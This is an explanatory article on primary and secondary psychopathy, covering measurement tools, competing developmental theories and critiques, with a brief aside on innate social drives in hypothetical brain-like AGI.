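# Primary and Secondary Psychopathy as Distinct Routes to Callousness

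## What psychopathy, callousness and the two variants are

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial behaviour. Most psychologists treat it as a matter of degree, with everyone somewhere on the scale and "psychopath" as shorthand for a person near the top. It is different from psychosis, because people with psychopathic traits generally reason normally and know what they are doing. Many of them have never attacked anyone. Psychopathy is not an official diagnosis in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook of American psychiatry. The DSM instead lists antisocial personality disorder, a broader category based mainly on a history of breaking rules. According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*, most estimates put true psychopathy at a little under 1 percent of the US population.

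Some callous people are calm, and very little frightens or upsets them. Others are anxious, sometimes severely, and treat people just as badly. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman proposed that these were two conditions with different origins, and psychologists now speak of "primary" and "secondary" psychopathy. But they use those two terms in more than one way, and this alone causes a good deal of confusion in the research.

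### One patient, and how adults get a score

The modern picture of psychopathy comes largely from Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist at a state hospital in Georgia, who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. One of his patients was Max, a quick-witted military veteran and boxer. In The New Republic's account, Max declared himself an unusually gifted artist while he was confined. He sculpted religious figures from chewed bread and gave them to the staff. He then asked to go out and buy paints, later for a private room to use as a studio, and finally for parole. The hospital granted every request. Promptly after his release, Max got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

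Cleckley drew 16 criteria from cases like this. Noba's *Psychopathy*, a textbook chapter, sorts them into signs of apparent good adjustment (charm, intelligence, an absence of nervousness), deviant behaviour (irresponsibility, failure to plan) and emotional impairment (no remorse, deceptiveness, an inability to love). Cleckley did not think such patients were inherently cruel, and attributed most of the harm they did to impulsive selfishness.

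Robert Hare, a psychologist who worked with prisoners, later turned the concept into a rating scale. Its current form, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), dominates research on offenders. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional records, and scores each of 20 items 0 (absent), 1 (present to some extent) or 2 (fully present), giving a total between 0 and 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups called facets, which pair up into two factors. The other two items count only towards the total. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* lists them as follows.

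| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 (0–16 points) | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation |
| | Affective | lack of remorse; shallow emotion; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Factor 2 (0–20 points) | Lifestyle | need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
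| | Antisocial | poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; breach of conditional release; criminal versatility |

Max's artistic genius would count towards grandiosity, his campaign for a studio towards manipulation, and the bar fight towards poor control of behaviour. But one episode would not be enough for a 2 on any item, because the items concern patterns across a whole life.

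North American researchers conventionally apply the word "psychopathy" to people with a total score of 30 or more. European samples score lower on average, and Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*, cite a suggested threshold of 25 for German-speaking countries. Researchers working from files without an interview often use 25 too. Among the 262 young violent offenders in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 15.2 percent counted as psychopathic at a cut-off of 25 and only 4.2 percent at 30. There is good evidence that people differ in degree and not in kind, so neither number marks a natural boundary. Most violent offenders score well below both. The 215 men whom Lehmann and colleagues studied in Berlin averaged 13.4, on ratings from files alone.

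Cleckley's list included an absence of nervousness, but the PCL-R has no such item. According to Noba, its coverage of good adjustment is limited and indirect. Much of the debate about the two variants comes from this omission, because a rater can give the same score of 32 to a man who never worries and a man who is anxious every day.

### Callous-unemotional traits in the young

Psychologists are reluctant to call a child a psychopath, so in children and adolescents they measure callous-unemotional (CU) traits instead. These traits are low empathy, lack of remorse and shallow emotion, and they correspond roughly to the affective facet of the adult checklist.

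The standard questionnaire is the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits. It has 24 statements, which the young person, a parent or a teacher rates from 0 ("not at all true") to 3. The scorer reverses the positively worded statements and adds everything up, giving a total between 0 and 72. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, quote a sample from each of its three subscales:

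- callousness: "Does not care who gets hurt to get what s/he wants"
- uncaring: "Cares about how well s/he does at school or work" (reversed)
- unemotional: "Does not show his/her emotions to others"

A child who feels very little and a child who feels a great deal but hides it can both earn the full 3 points on that last statement. The inventory records how a child comes across to others, but not why. It also has no single agreed threshold for a high score. The Louisiana State University web page *Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU)* offers tables for comparing a child with a normative sample and points to several competing ways to set one.

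For diagnosis, the fifth edition of the DSM has a yes-or-no version. A clinician first has to establish conduct disorder, which *Cultivating conscience* summarises as at least three of 15 behaviours within a year, from aggression and destruction of property to theft and running away. The clinician can then add the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions" if the child has persistently shown at least two of four characteristics:

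- lack of remorse or guilt
- callous lack of empathy
- unconcern about performance, at school for instance
- shallow or deficient emotion

These must have lasted at least 12 months and must appear across several relationships and settings. A teenager who is cold only towards a stepfather does not qualify. The *International Classification of Diseases*, the World Health Organization's equivalent of the DSM, has the same specifier. Tomlinson and colleagues note that it also allows the specifier for oppositional defiant disorder, a milder diagnosis of angry and defiant behaviour. None of these criteria requires anxiety or rules it out.

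### Primary and secondary variants

Researchers therefore need another instrument, usually an anxiety questionnaire, to divide callous people into variants. People high in psychopathic or CU traits belong to the **primary variant** if their anxiety is low and to the **secondary variant** if it is high. Kimonis (2023), in *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model*, observes that the two groups often cannot be told apart by how callous they are.

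A child's CU score is a poor guide to which variant the child belongs to. Tomlinson and colleagues correlated parents' reports of CU traits and anxiety in two samples of twins, 1,196 American children and 13,486 British seven-year-olds. The correlation was 0.17 in the American sample and −0.03 in the British one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So it is not unusual for callous children to be anxious, though it is less clear how common they are. Kimonis reports that across studies of antisocial groups, the secondary variant makes up 4 to 30 percent and the primary variant 13 to 41 percent. Ranges that wide suggest that researchers are using different cutoffs.

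Neither definition mentions childhood, but the literature is inconsistent about this. Kimonis describes secondary psychopathy as high psychopathic traits together with high anxiety and a marked history of adversity. Other researchers have sorted young people by maltreatment or post-traumatic stress and left anxiety out. In *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits*, Todorov, Kohls and colleagues (2024) object that anxiety is a symptom while maltreatment is a suspected cause, so sorting by one may not identify the same children as sorting by the other.

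They are right, and defining the secondary variant by a history of abuse creates a worse problem. If researchers label callous teenagers "secondary" because they were abused, they learn nothing from finding that the secondary group suffered more abuse, since the sorting guaranteed that result. Sorting the teenagers by anxiety instead lets researchers test whether the groups' childhoods differ.

One of Karpman's patients met one criterion for secondary psychopathy but not clearly the other. Sylvia Budd, whose case Kimonis recounts, stole, set fires and attacked other children from an early age, and felt no remorse. Karpman classed her as secondary because he could attribute her conduct to her mother's rejection and neglect. He described no specific symptoms of anxiety and only conjectured that "neurotic conflicts" lay beneath her rages, so nobody can say which variant she belonged to by the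 anxiety definition.

### The same words for two sets of traits

So far "primary" and "secondary" have referred to kinds of people, but many papers use them for two sets of traits that everyone has to some degree. Here primary psychopathy covers the Factor 1 traits (manipulation and lack of feeling), and secondary psychopathy covers the Factor 2 traits (an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle). Many people are high on both.

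The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, a 26-item questionnaire for people outside prisons and clinics, follows this usage in its two subscales. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* quotes one of the 16 primary items, "People who are stupid enough to get ripped off usually deserve it", and one of the 10 secondary items, "I don't plan anything very far in advance". Neither subscale measures anxiety. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* uses the scale but notes that the labels more commonly refer to variants that differ in anxiety. The scale's division into two traits is also doubtful. *Risky Sexual Behavior and Psychopathy* drops seven items and uses three factors (egocentric, antisocial and callous), on the grounds that this structure fits the data better.

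Two invented offenders show how the usages come apart. Both score 31 on the PCL-R, above even the stricter cut-off.

| | Neil | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 (out of 16) | 14 | 12 |
| Factor 2 (out of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| Two remaining items (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| PCL-R total (out of 40) | 31 | 31 |
| Anxiety, compared with other offenders | higher than 92% | higher than 15% |
| Label by anxiety (kind of person) | secondary | primary |
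| Label by stronger factor (set of traits) | primary | secondary |

Neil is more manipulative and unfeeling than Owen, and highly anxious. Owen is more impulsive, has a longer criminal record, and worries about hardly anything. Each man has opposite labels under the two usages. A claim such as "secondary psychopaths respond better to therapy" could be true of Neil and false of Owen, or the reverse, depending on which usage the speaker means.

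Owen is a plausible case. Lehmann and colleagues call it "simplistic" to equate primary and secondary psychopathy with Factors 1 and 2, partly because an earlier study of offenders with extreme PCL-R scores had found a primary subtype that also scored very high on the antisocial facet.

The confusion persists because the two usages overlap a little. *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy* notes that only the secondary set of traits goes with high neuroticism, a general tendency towards worry and distress. But it also gives the usual correlation between the two sets of traits as 0.40 to 0.50, so people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The overlap between the usages is too weak to justify treating a Factor 2 score as a stand-in for anxiety.

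Coelho, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Psychopathy*, gave the Levenson scale and a list of 72 possible fears to 554 adults in Portugal and split each subscale at its median. Those high only on the secondary subscale (135 people) reported more fears than those high only on the primary subscale (98) or on neither (139), especially fears of criticism, rejection and ridicule. The paper presents this as a finding about people with secondary psychopathy, but everyone in that group scored below the median for callousness and manipulation. They are impulsive people with social fears, so they don't match the secondary variant, which is supposed to consist of callous people with anxiety. The comparison left out the 182 participants, a third of the sample, who scored high on both subscales. Any anxious and callous people in the survey were most likely among them.

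Using "variant" for the calm and the anxious kinds of people, and "Factor 1" or "Factor 2" for the traits, avoids confusing the people with the traits.

### Phenotype, equifinality and phenocopy

A *phenotype* is the set of characteristics that an observer can see or measure in an organism, as opposed to the genes behind them. The callous phenotype is the observable pattern of not caring about others' welfare, whatever its cause. The PCL-R and the CU questionnaires measure only phenotypes, not their causes.

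*Equifinality* means different starting points or causes can lead to the same outcome. Todorov and colleagues use the word for the possibility that people with the two variants had different kinds of bad childhood, such as neglect in one case and abuse in the other, and ended up similarly callous.

A *phenocopy* is an environmentally caused condition that looks like a genetically caused one. For example, meningitis can leave a child with deafness that resembles the deafness caused by an inherited mutation. Some psychologists have suggested that secondary CU traits are a phenocopy of primary ones, an adaptation to adversity that mimics an inherited condition. Tomlinson and colleagues repeat the term "behavioral phenocopy" for this idea.

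The phenocopy claim is much stronger than equifinality because it requires one route to be mainly genetic and the other mainly environmental. Equifinality could hold if both routes were mixtures, or even if both were largely inherited. Kimonis, for example, thinks the secondary route begins with an emotional sensitivity already evident at birth, which harsh parenting then turns into callousness. If she is right, there are two routes, but the secondary one is not purely environmental. Evidence that people become callous by different routes therefore does not by itself show that one route is mainly genetic and the other mainly environmental.

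### Innate drives and brain-like AGI

The same problem, one outcome with several possible causes, could arise in a machine. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works on *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind). It would learn the way he thinks the human brain does, by a kind of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that it tends to get more. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number.

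In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that the brain has a reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, made up of *innate drives*, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Some of these drives are social, meaning that other people's feelings or opinions trigger them. Humans got their social drives from evolution, but programmers would have to write them for a brain-like AGI. Byrnes says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody has yet worked out what code would produce good prosocial motivations. An AGI that lacked a social drive might show much the same indifference to people as one that had the drive but never learned to apply it to humans.

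## The case for two routes: an inherited deficit and an acquired one

According to the two-route theory, the same callous behaviour can develop in two ways. Some people inherit weak versions of the emotions that make other people's suffering matter to them. Others start with normal or even unusually strong versions of these emotions but lose the use of them through mistreatment. Supporters of the theory disagree about what happens to this second group, so they predict different research findings.

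### Karpman's two kinds of patient

Karpman, who worked at a large public psychiatric hospital in Washington DC, thought psychiatrists were diagnosing people by their conduct. A patient who stole, lied and attacked people got the label "psychopathic personality" whatever the cause. In 1941 he proposed dividing these patients into two groups, using the same distinction doctors make for seizures. Doctors call seizures *symptomatic* when something else, such as a tumour, causes them, and *idiopathic* when they can find no cause.

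In symptomatic, or secondary, cases, a clinician could trace the behaviour to something in the patient's life and to underlying anxiety, depression or guilt. Sylvia Budd, whose conduct Karpman blamed on her mother's rejection, once broke into a home and burned the clothes she found there, which brought her no profit. Karpman explained such acts as emotional release from feelings the patient could not bear. They also tended to make things worse, because a child who sets fires is treated more harshly at home and becomes angrier.

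In *The Myth of the Psychopathic Personality* (1948), Karpman described the remaining cases, the idiopathic or primary ones, as a small group whose behaviour seemed to have no psychological cause, "even when definite effort has been made" to find one. These people had virtually no conscience, guilt or generous feeling, and followed their impulses without restraint. He named their condition *anethopathy* and judged it "as close to the constitutional as can be found", meaning close to inborn.

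Karpman considered secondary patients far more treatable than most psychiatrists believed, because he thought emotional conflicts drove their crimes and psychotherapy that resolved the conflicts should reduce the crimes. He also wanted his profession to drop the term "psychopathic personality". He thought the secondary patients had neuroses or psychoses and should get those diagnoses, while the few primary patients had anethopathy. He therefore saw what psychologists now call secondary psychopathy as mostly a misdiagnosis. The modern secondary variant is a narrower group than his, because its members have to score high on callousness and not merely behave badly for neurotic reasons.

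His evidence came from case histories, and for the primary group it was only the absence of any known cruelty or neglect in the patient's childhood. A clinician may miss such a history, especially if the patient lies fluently and nobody else is around to ask.

Karpman does not seem to have settled the matter either. Todorov and colleagues report that he first attributed primary psychopathy to genes but later allowed that parental rejection or neglect could contribute to it too. That is hard to reconcile with the 1948 summary, where the primary patients appear to have no psychological cause at all. But in 1947 he had published *Passive Parasitic Psychopathy*, whose subtitle refers to the "psychogenesis", or psychological origin, of the idiopathic type. If neglect can contribute to both forms, then a calm, callous teenager with a neglectful mother fits the theory, and a clinician cannot tell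 which form a patient has from a bad childhood alone. Todorov and colleagues read Karpman as distinguishing the two forms mainly by anxiety.

### Splitting by anxiety

In *A Study of Anxiety in the Sociopathic Personality* (1957), David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, measured anxiety, which Karpman had never done. "Sociopath" was a common American word for psychopath at the time. Lykken divided inmates with a reputation as sociopaths by how well they fitted Cleckley's description. He called those who fitted it well primary sociopaths and the rest neurotic sociopaths, and compared both groups with non-offenders.

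One of his tests was a "mental maze", a panel of levers on which participants had to learn a long sequence of correct presses. At each step, one of the wrong levers also gave an electric shock. The participants' task was only to learn the sequence, so whether they avoided the shocks depended on how much the shocks bothered them. All three groups learned the sequence about equally well, but the primary sociopaths were the worst at avoiding the shocks. Their palms also sweated less at the sound of a buzzer that Lykken had paired with shock.

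Cleckley's description includes an absence of nervousness, so Lykken had chosen his primary group partly for being calm. Their low anxiety on his questionnaire is therefore unsurprising. The maze results are better evidence, because the group were not selected for ignoring electric shocks.

Later researchers separated the two groups more directly. Zwaanswijk, van Geel and colleagues, in *Variants of psychopathy, and the dependence on gender, age, and ethnic background*, credit Ronald Blackburn with finding them in data on male offenders in 1975, one group low in neuroticism and the other anxious, depressed and impulsive. Frick, Lilienfeld and colleagues (1999) summarise research finding that psychopathic people with low anxiety tend to do worse than anxious ones at passive avoidance (learning to hold back a response that brings punishment), which is similar to Lykken's result.

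The usual explanation for why a person who ignores shocks would also be callous involves childhood discipline. Most toddlers who hit a sibling feel uneasy when a parent scolds them, and after enough scoldings they feel uneasy at the thought of hitting. *Callous-unemotional traits and anxiety in adolescents* traces the primary variant's low anxiety to a fearless temperament and a lack of emotional response to caregivers after misbehaving. A child like this understands the scolding but never comes to feel uneasy about hitting.

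Fearlessness can only be part of the explanation, though. Plenty of people who are hard to frighten are kind, and a child with no fear of punishment could still refrain from hitting his sister because her crying upsets him. A complete account of the inherited route must also include a weak response to other people's distress, which Lykken's lever and buzzer tasks did not measure.

### How trauma could produce callousness

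The acquired route is harder to explain than the inherited one, because abuse usually makes children more fearful and upset. Supporters of the theory have to say how that fear and distress could lead to having little concern for others.

Porter (1996), in *Without Conscience or Without Active Conscience*, proposed that secondary psychopathy develops through a process like post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). As the title suggests, primary psychopaths never develop a conscience, while secondary psychopaths develop one that later stops working. For example, a seven-year-old whose stepfather beats him most evenings might start out as an ordinary boy who gets upset when his little sister cries. During the beatings he learns to *dissociate*, or detach himself so that they seem to be happening to somebody else. This brings some relief, so he keeps doing it, and after a few years the detachment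 is habitual and his emotions are disconnected from his thoughts and actions. When he hits his sister, he knows that she is in pain and that he caused it, but he no longer feels the distress that used to stop him.

If this account is right, the boy should have shown ordinary guilt and sympathy before the abuse, and teachers or relatives might remember it. A child with an inherited deficit should have been unusually cold from an early age, whatever happened at home. Porter's theory also predicts more dissociation in secondary than in primary psychopaths, though researchers have mostly failed to find this consistently.

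Patricia Kerig, a clinical psychologist who works with traumatised and delinquent adolescents, developed a related idea with Stephen Becker in 2010 under the name *acquired callousness*. Its central mechanism is emotional numbing, a recognised symptom of post-traumatic stress in which people lose much of their ability to feel. It runs roughly like this:

1. Someone close to the child, often a parent, hurts or terrifies them repeatedly.
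2. The child feels intense fear and sadness and has no way to escape or get comfort.
3. The child copes by shutting those feelings down.
4. The shutdown persists outside the home and becomes the child's normal state.
5. A teenager who no longer feels much fear or sadness has little to draw on when someone else is frightened or sad, and treats people accordingly.

Clinicians call the third step *overmodulation*, meaning too much control over emotion. Many traumatised people have the opposite problem and flare up at small provocations. Kerig's theory applies to those who suppress their emotions, and holds that their coldness is a way of surviving.

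If she is right, numbing should account for the link between trauma and callousness. Among teenagers who are equally numb, those with more trauma should be hardly more callous than those with less. Violence by people the child knows should also do more damage than car crashes or floods. The most distinctive prediction is that the feelings still exist beneath the numbness. A numb teenager might say that a film of someone in pain left him cold, even though his heart rate changed as he watched. A person on the inherited route should report little feeling and also show little physical reaction.

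Bennett, in a dissertation that Kerig supervised, looked for such differences in the bodily responses of 361 detained adolescents (265 boys and 96 girls). She sorted them by symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and two groups high in CU traits emerged, which she called primary and acquired. Sorting this way follows from the theory, but it is circular in the same way as sorting by abuse, because numbing is a symptom of post-traumatic stress. Measurements of heart rate or sweating are more informative because they were not used to sort the adolescents.

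### An evolutionary version

Porter and Kerig tried to explain how a particular child becomes callous, while the psychologist Linda Mealey wanted to know why human populations contain callous people at all. Her answer, in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do.

Her starting point was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A typical version has these payoffs:

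| | Other player cooperates | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | you get 3, they get 3 | you get 0, they get 5 |
| You cheat | you get 5, they get 0 | you get 1, they get 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by cheating (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players cheat, they get only 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In real life people meet repeatedly and remember who cheated them, so a known cheat soon finds nobody willing to cooperate. Following the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, Mealey argued that guilt, love and shame evolved because they push people to cooperate even when cheating would benefit them more at that moment. Others can trust someone who reliably feels guilty, and that person benefits from their trust.

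A society full of trusting people is also a good place for a cheat. One swindler in a village of a hundred meets honest people nearly every time. Forty swindlers would often meet each other, and the remaining villagers would be wary. Cheating therefore works best when it is rare, and natural selection can keep a small number of cheats in the population indefinitely. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

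Mealey thought two mechanisms kept these cheats in the population. Primary sociopaths have genes that commit them to cheating. They inherit a nervous system that reacts weakly to ordinary events, seek out excitement to compensate, and never acquire the social emotions. They can work out what other people think and want, but they don't share their feelings. Secondary sociopaths are less extreme genetically, and circumstances push them into cheating. Neglectful or inconsistent parents leave a child with poor social skills, more popular children reject him, and he joins other rejected children who admire him for stealing. He competes for status this way because he would lose an honest competition.

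She predicted that primary sociopaths would make up a small and roughly constant share of every society and come from every social class. The number of secondary sociopaths would rise and fall with social conditions. Nearly all of them would come from poor backgrounds, so almost any sociopath from a wealthy family would be a primary one.

Mealey cites a 1987 study by James Satterfield, who compared the arrest records of young people at high biological risk with those of a control group. The high-risk group were seven times as likely as the controls to have an arrest record in the lower class, 25 times as likely in the middle class, and 28 times as likely in the upper class. This fits the idea that antisocial people from comfortable homes mostly became antisocial through the inherited route, but it also fits a single route with several contributing causes. Very few controls from comfortable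 homes were arrested, so even a small absolute increase in risk would produce a large ratio.

Unlike Porter's and Kerig's, Mealey's secondary sociopaths have normal emotions and a normal level of anxiety. They cheat often, but not necessarily coldly, and some of them would probably score too low on callousness to count as the secondary variant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also differ genetically from both primary sociopaths and everyone else, because their genes affect how they respond to their surroundings. They are therefore not purely products of their environment, although Mealey applied the word "phenocopy" to them. In a later article, *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not*, she argued that only the primary form was a discrete category, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that psychopathic traits vary by degree.

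Her proposals for the two groups were quite different. She thought trying to give primary sociopaths a conscience was mostly futile, and that society should appeal to their self-interest. Punishment should be swift and predictable, since distant threats barely affect them, and they should have exciting legal ways to make a living, such as being stuntmen, racing drivers or talk-show hosts. For secondary sociopaths she recommended preventive measures such as training for parents, less social inequality and more opportunities for disadvantaged children.

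### The modern version

Current researchers have mostly dropped the evolutionary argument but kept the idea of two origins. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, for example, links the primary variant to genetically based deficits in emotional arousal. Tomlinson and colleagues, including the developmental psychologist Essi Viding, note that little research had directly tested whether the secondary variant is a phenocopy. Viding has mostly studied the inherited route, and Kimonis the acquired one.

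Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, stress that no gene produces psychopathy directly. Genes affect how a child's brain handles emotion, and this makes callousness more likely. Children with behaviour problems and high CU traits tend to pay less attention to frightened or sad faces, look less at their caregivers' eyes, and show weaker brain responses to other people's pain. They do not seem to have trouble understanding what others intend.

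The psychologist Martin Hoffman's account of early kindness, which Mealey relied on, suggests why this would matter. A very young child who hears another child crying becomes upset too, and comforting the other child brings relief. So kindness is rewarding and cruelty unpleasant long before the child can reason about either. A child who barely registers another's crying learns neither lesson, and this supplies what was missing from the fearlessness explanation.

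An inherited risk can also affect how other people treat a child. A toddler who ignores scolding and rarely seeks affection may exhaust his parents until they become harsh or distant. Viding and McCrory discuss this as *gene–environment correlation*. Harsh parenting in a callous child's history could therefore be partly a result of the child's temperament. Viding and McCrory also report that a protective environment can counteract the inherited risk.

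Kimonis starts with a different sort of child and a problem that Porter left unsolved. Estimates of the share of children whose parents maltreat them range from 10 to 36 percent, but only a small minority of those children become both callous and highly anxious. Trauma alone cannot explain why some maltreated children develop this way and others do not. She proposes that those who do were unusually sensitive to begin with.

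Children who develop secondary psychopathy react intensely to small things as babies and take a long time to calm down. Parents find this exhausting, and some respond with growing hostility or violence. A warm parent ordinarily helps a frightened child calm down, but here the child is frightened of the parent. The body's stress system switches on repeatedly, causing wear and tear known as *allostatic load*. Past a certain point, which Kimonis calls allostatic overload, the system no longer regulates itself properly. She thinks this damage produces a callousness that resembles the primary kind.

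This differs from Kerig's account, in which the coldness is a defence the child has learned. A teenager might unlearn a defence in a safe enough setting, but damage to the stress system could be harder to reverse, which would make early treatment more urgent. Some hormonal evidence supports Kimonis's account. Among 232 incarcerated adolescents, she and her colleagues found that the secondary group had the highest ratio of cortisol, a stress hormone, to DHEA, which may protect against cortisol's harmful effects. A high ratio is a sign of chronic stress. But measurements in the late teens cannot establish that the stress came before the callousness, and studies of cortisol alone have had mixed results.

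### What the theory predicts

Despite these disagreements, the versions have enough in common to yield four predictions. Each needs its own test, because one can be true while another is false. For example, callous people might divide clearly into calm and anxious groups that have the same causes, or their callousness might have different causes but respond to the same treatment.

1. Highly callous people should form two recognisable groups, one calm and one anxious. Zwaanswijk and colleagues expected to find four groups among Dutch adolescents: these two, a group that was anxious but not callous, and a group that was neither. If anxiety instead varies smoothly among callous people, any line between the variants is arbitrary.

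2. The two groups should have different causes. Genetic differences should account for more of the callousness in the primary variant, and abuse or other adversity for more of it in the secondary variant. Karpman's later view and Kimonis's model both soften this prediction, since he allowed neglect a part in the primary form and she gives inborn temperament a part in the secondary one.

3. People with the primary variant should react weakly to threats and to other people's distress. Those with the secondary variant should react normally or even strongly, at least in their bodies and brains, however cold they appear. Gao and Raine (2024), in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths*, tested the part about threats by recording the heart rate and sweating of 92 adolescents during a countdown, after earlier studies had given mixed results.

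4. The two groups should benefit from different treatments. Therapy for anxiety or trauma should make people with the secondary variant less callous, because it removes what is suppressing their concern for others. It should do much less for the primary variant, which has no such concern waiting underneath. Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits*, put the two kinds of children to a direct comparison. The theory does not require the primary variant to be untreatable, as Karpman and Mealey tended to assume. If Viding and McCrory are right that a good environment can offset inherited risk, some treatment could work for these children too, but it would have to work in a different way.

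## The case against two distinct routes

Critics of the two-route theory disagree with each other about what is wrong with it. Some would not classify the anxious group as psychopathic. Others doubt that there are distinct groups, and still others think there are more than two. The most radical critics doubt that callous people have an emotional deficit.

### A different disorder that resembles psychopathy

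By 1948 Karpman wanted to stop classifying secondary patients as psychopaths. *The Myth of the Psychopathic Personality* gives an example of the diagnosis he thought psychiatrists should record instead: "manic-depressive psychosis, hypomania, antisocial delinquent trends". This diagnosis puts the illness first and treats the crimes as one of its features.

Today the most likely replacement diagnoses are PTSD and *borderline personality disorder*, a pattern of unstable moods and relationships, impulsive acts and intense fear of abandonment. A woman with this disorder might lie to keep a boyfriend from leaving, threaten him when he goes, and show no concern for how this affects him. Someone reading her file could easily score her for manipulation, poor control of behaviour and lack of empathy, even though she was mostly panicking.

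Research in prisons gives this view some support. *PTSD in prison settings* (2019), a systematic review, found no study in which PTSD was significantly more common among prisoners with primary psychopathy, and one in which it was less common. Among imprisoned women, PTSD was most consistently associated with borderline personality disorder. This pattern makes sense if trauma produces something other than psychopathy. But the findings on callousness conflict. One study of detained boys found no link between PTSD and callous-unemotional traits, while another found that boys with PTSD were more callous.

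*Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021) tentatively suggests a different diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder. Many lifelong offenders meet its criteria, but only a small fraction of those count as psychopathic. As a group, they tend to come from harsh families and to have had problems in early brain development, which may not be true of psychopaths. But the suggestion relies on Mealey's picture of secondary sociopaths, some of whom would not be callous enough to count as the secondary variant.

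The core psychopathic traits are mostly no milder in the secondary group than in the primary group, though one would expect them to be if the secondary group had a different disorder. *The Psychopathic Personality* (Paiva-Salisbury, 2017) describes a study of violent men whose PCL-R scores were in the top third of their sample. Jennifer Skeem and her colleagues sorted these men by PCL-R scores and anxiety together, so the groups could have differed on either. They differed in anxiety but had almost identical PCL-R profiles. In Paiva-Salisbury's own sample of 377 adults involved with the criminal justice system, the two groups also did not differ in "meanness", a trait close to callousness.

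Another finding counts against PTSD as the replacement diagnosis. In a study of adolescent offenders that Paiva-Salisbury also describes, the secondary group recalled more past symptoms of post-traumatic stress but were no more likely to have PTSD at the time. Karpman's own example, Sylvia Budd, also fits his distinction poorly. By Kimonis's account, she lied pathologically, had shallow emotions and was indifferent to punishment. These are nearly all the traits that Karpman reserved for primary patients, or anethopaths.

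A defender of Karpman can answer that two disorders may look identical on a checklist, much as different kinds of diabetes share symptoms. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have different causes, but both raise blood sugar. Diabetes insipidus shares their name because it also causes thirst and heavy urination, but it leaves blood sugar normal. Calling both variants "psychopathy" is reasonable only if calm and anxious people share a fault beneath their behaviour, as people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes do.

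Karpman's view would be hard to defend if secondary patients recovered from their trauma or borderline symptoms but stayed just as callous. If their callousness went away too, that would support Karpman's view, but also Kerig's view that trauma makes people callous by numbing them, since Karpman and Kerig differ here mainly over what to call the patient.

### Callousness and anxiety as matters of degree

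Suppose callousness and anxiety were completely unrelated in a population of 10,000 children, and the population contained no variants of psychopathy. A researcher who took the 1,000 most callous children and split them at the average level of anxiety would still get about 500 calm callous children and 500 anxious ones. Splitting them by height would also produce two groups, so getting two groups this way is not evidence of two variants.

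Real children come close to this, since Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no correlation between CU traits and anxiety in their larger twin sample. On the continuum view, everyone falls somewhere on separate scales of callousness, anxiety and childhood adversity, and "secondary psychopathy" is a name for scoring high on all three.

Some researchers set the boundaries between groups themselves. Cecil, McCrory and colleagues (2017), in *Characterising youth with callous–unemotional traits and concurrent anxiety*, used cut-offs for the severity of both traits because it was unclear how clinicians could use groups derived from a statistical analysis. A clinician can apply a cut-off to a single child. That makes cut-offs useful, but it gives no reason to think that children just above one differ in kind from those just below it.

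Psychologists look for real boundaries with *taxometric* methods. In one of these, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), the researcher lines people up by one trait, such as lack of remorse, and cuts the line at many points. At each cut, the researcher works out how much higher the people above it score, on average, on a second trait, such as lying. For example, 100 people might be scored from 0 to 10 on lying. If the first 50 are ordinary people who all score 2 and the last 50 are a distinct type who all score 8, the difference is largest where the cut falls between the types. If scores instead rise steadily from 0 to 10 along the line, the difference is the same at every cut.

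| Where the cut falls | Difference with two types | Difference with a steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| After the 10th person | 3.3 | 5 |
| After the 50th person | 6 | 5 |
| After the 90th person | 3.3 | 5 |

Real data are much messier, so researchers usually apply several such methods and see whether they agree. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* (2007) applied MAMBAC and two related methods to young people and found that those with psychopathic features did not form a separate category. Studies of adult offenders have mostly found the same.

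These studies are weaker evidence against the two variants than they first appear. They compared psychopathic people with everyone else, and did not look for a boundary between calm and anxious people within the psychopathic group. A trait that varies smoothly can also have more than one kind of cause. Height varies smoothly, but one man may be very short because his parents are short, and another because he starved as a child.

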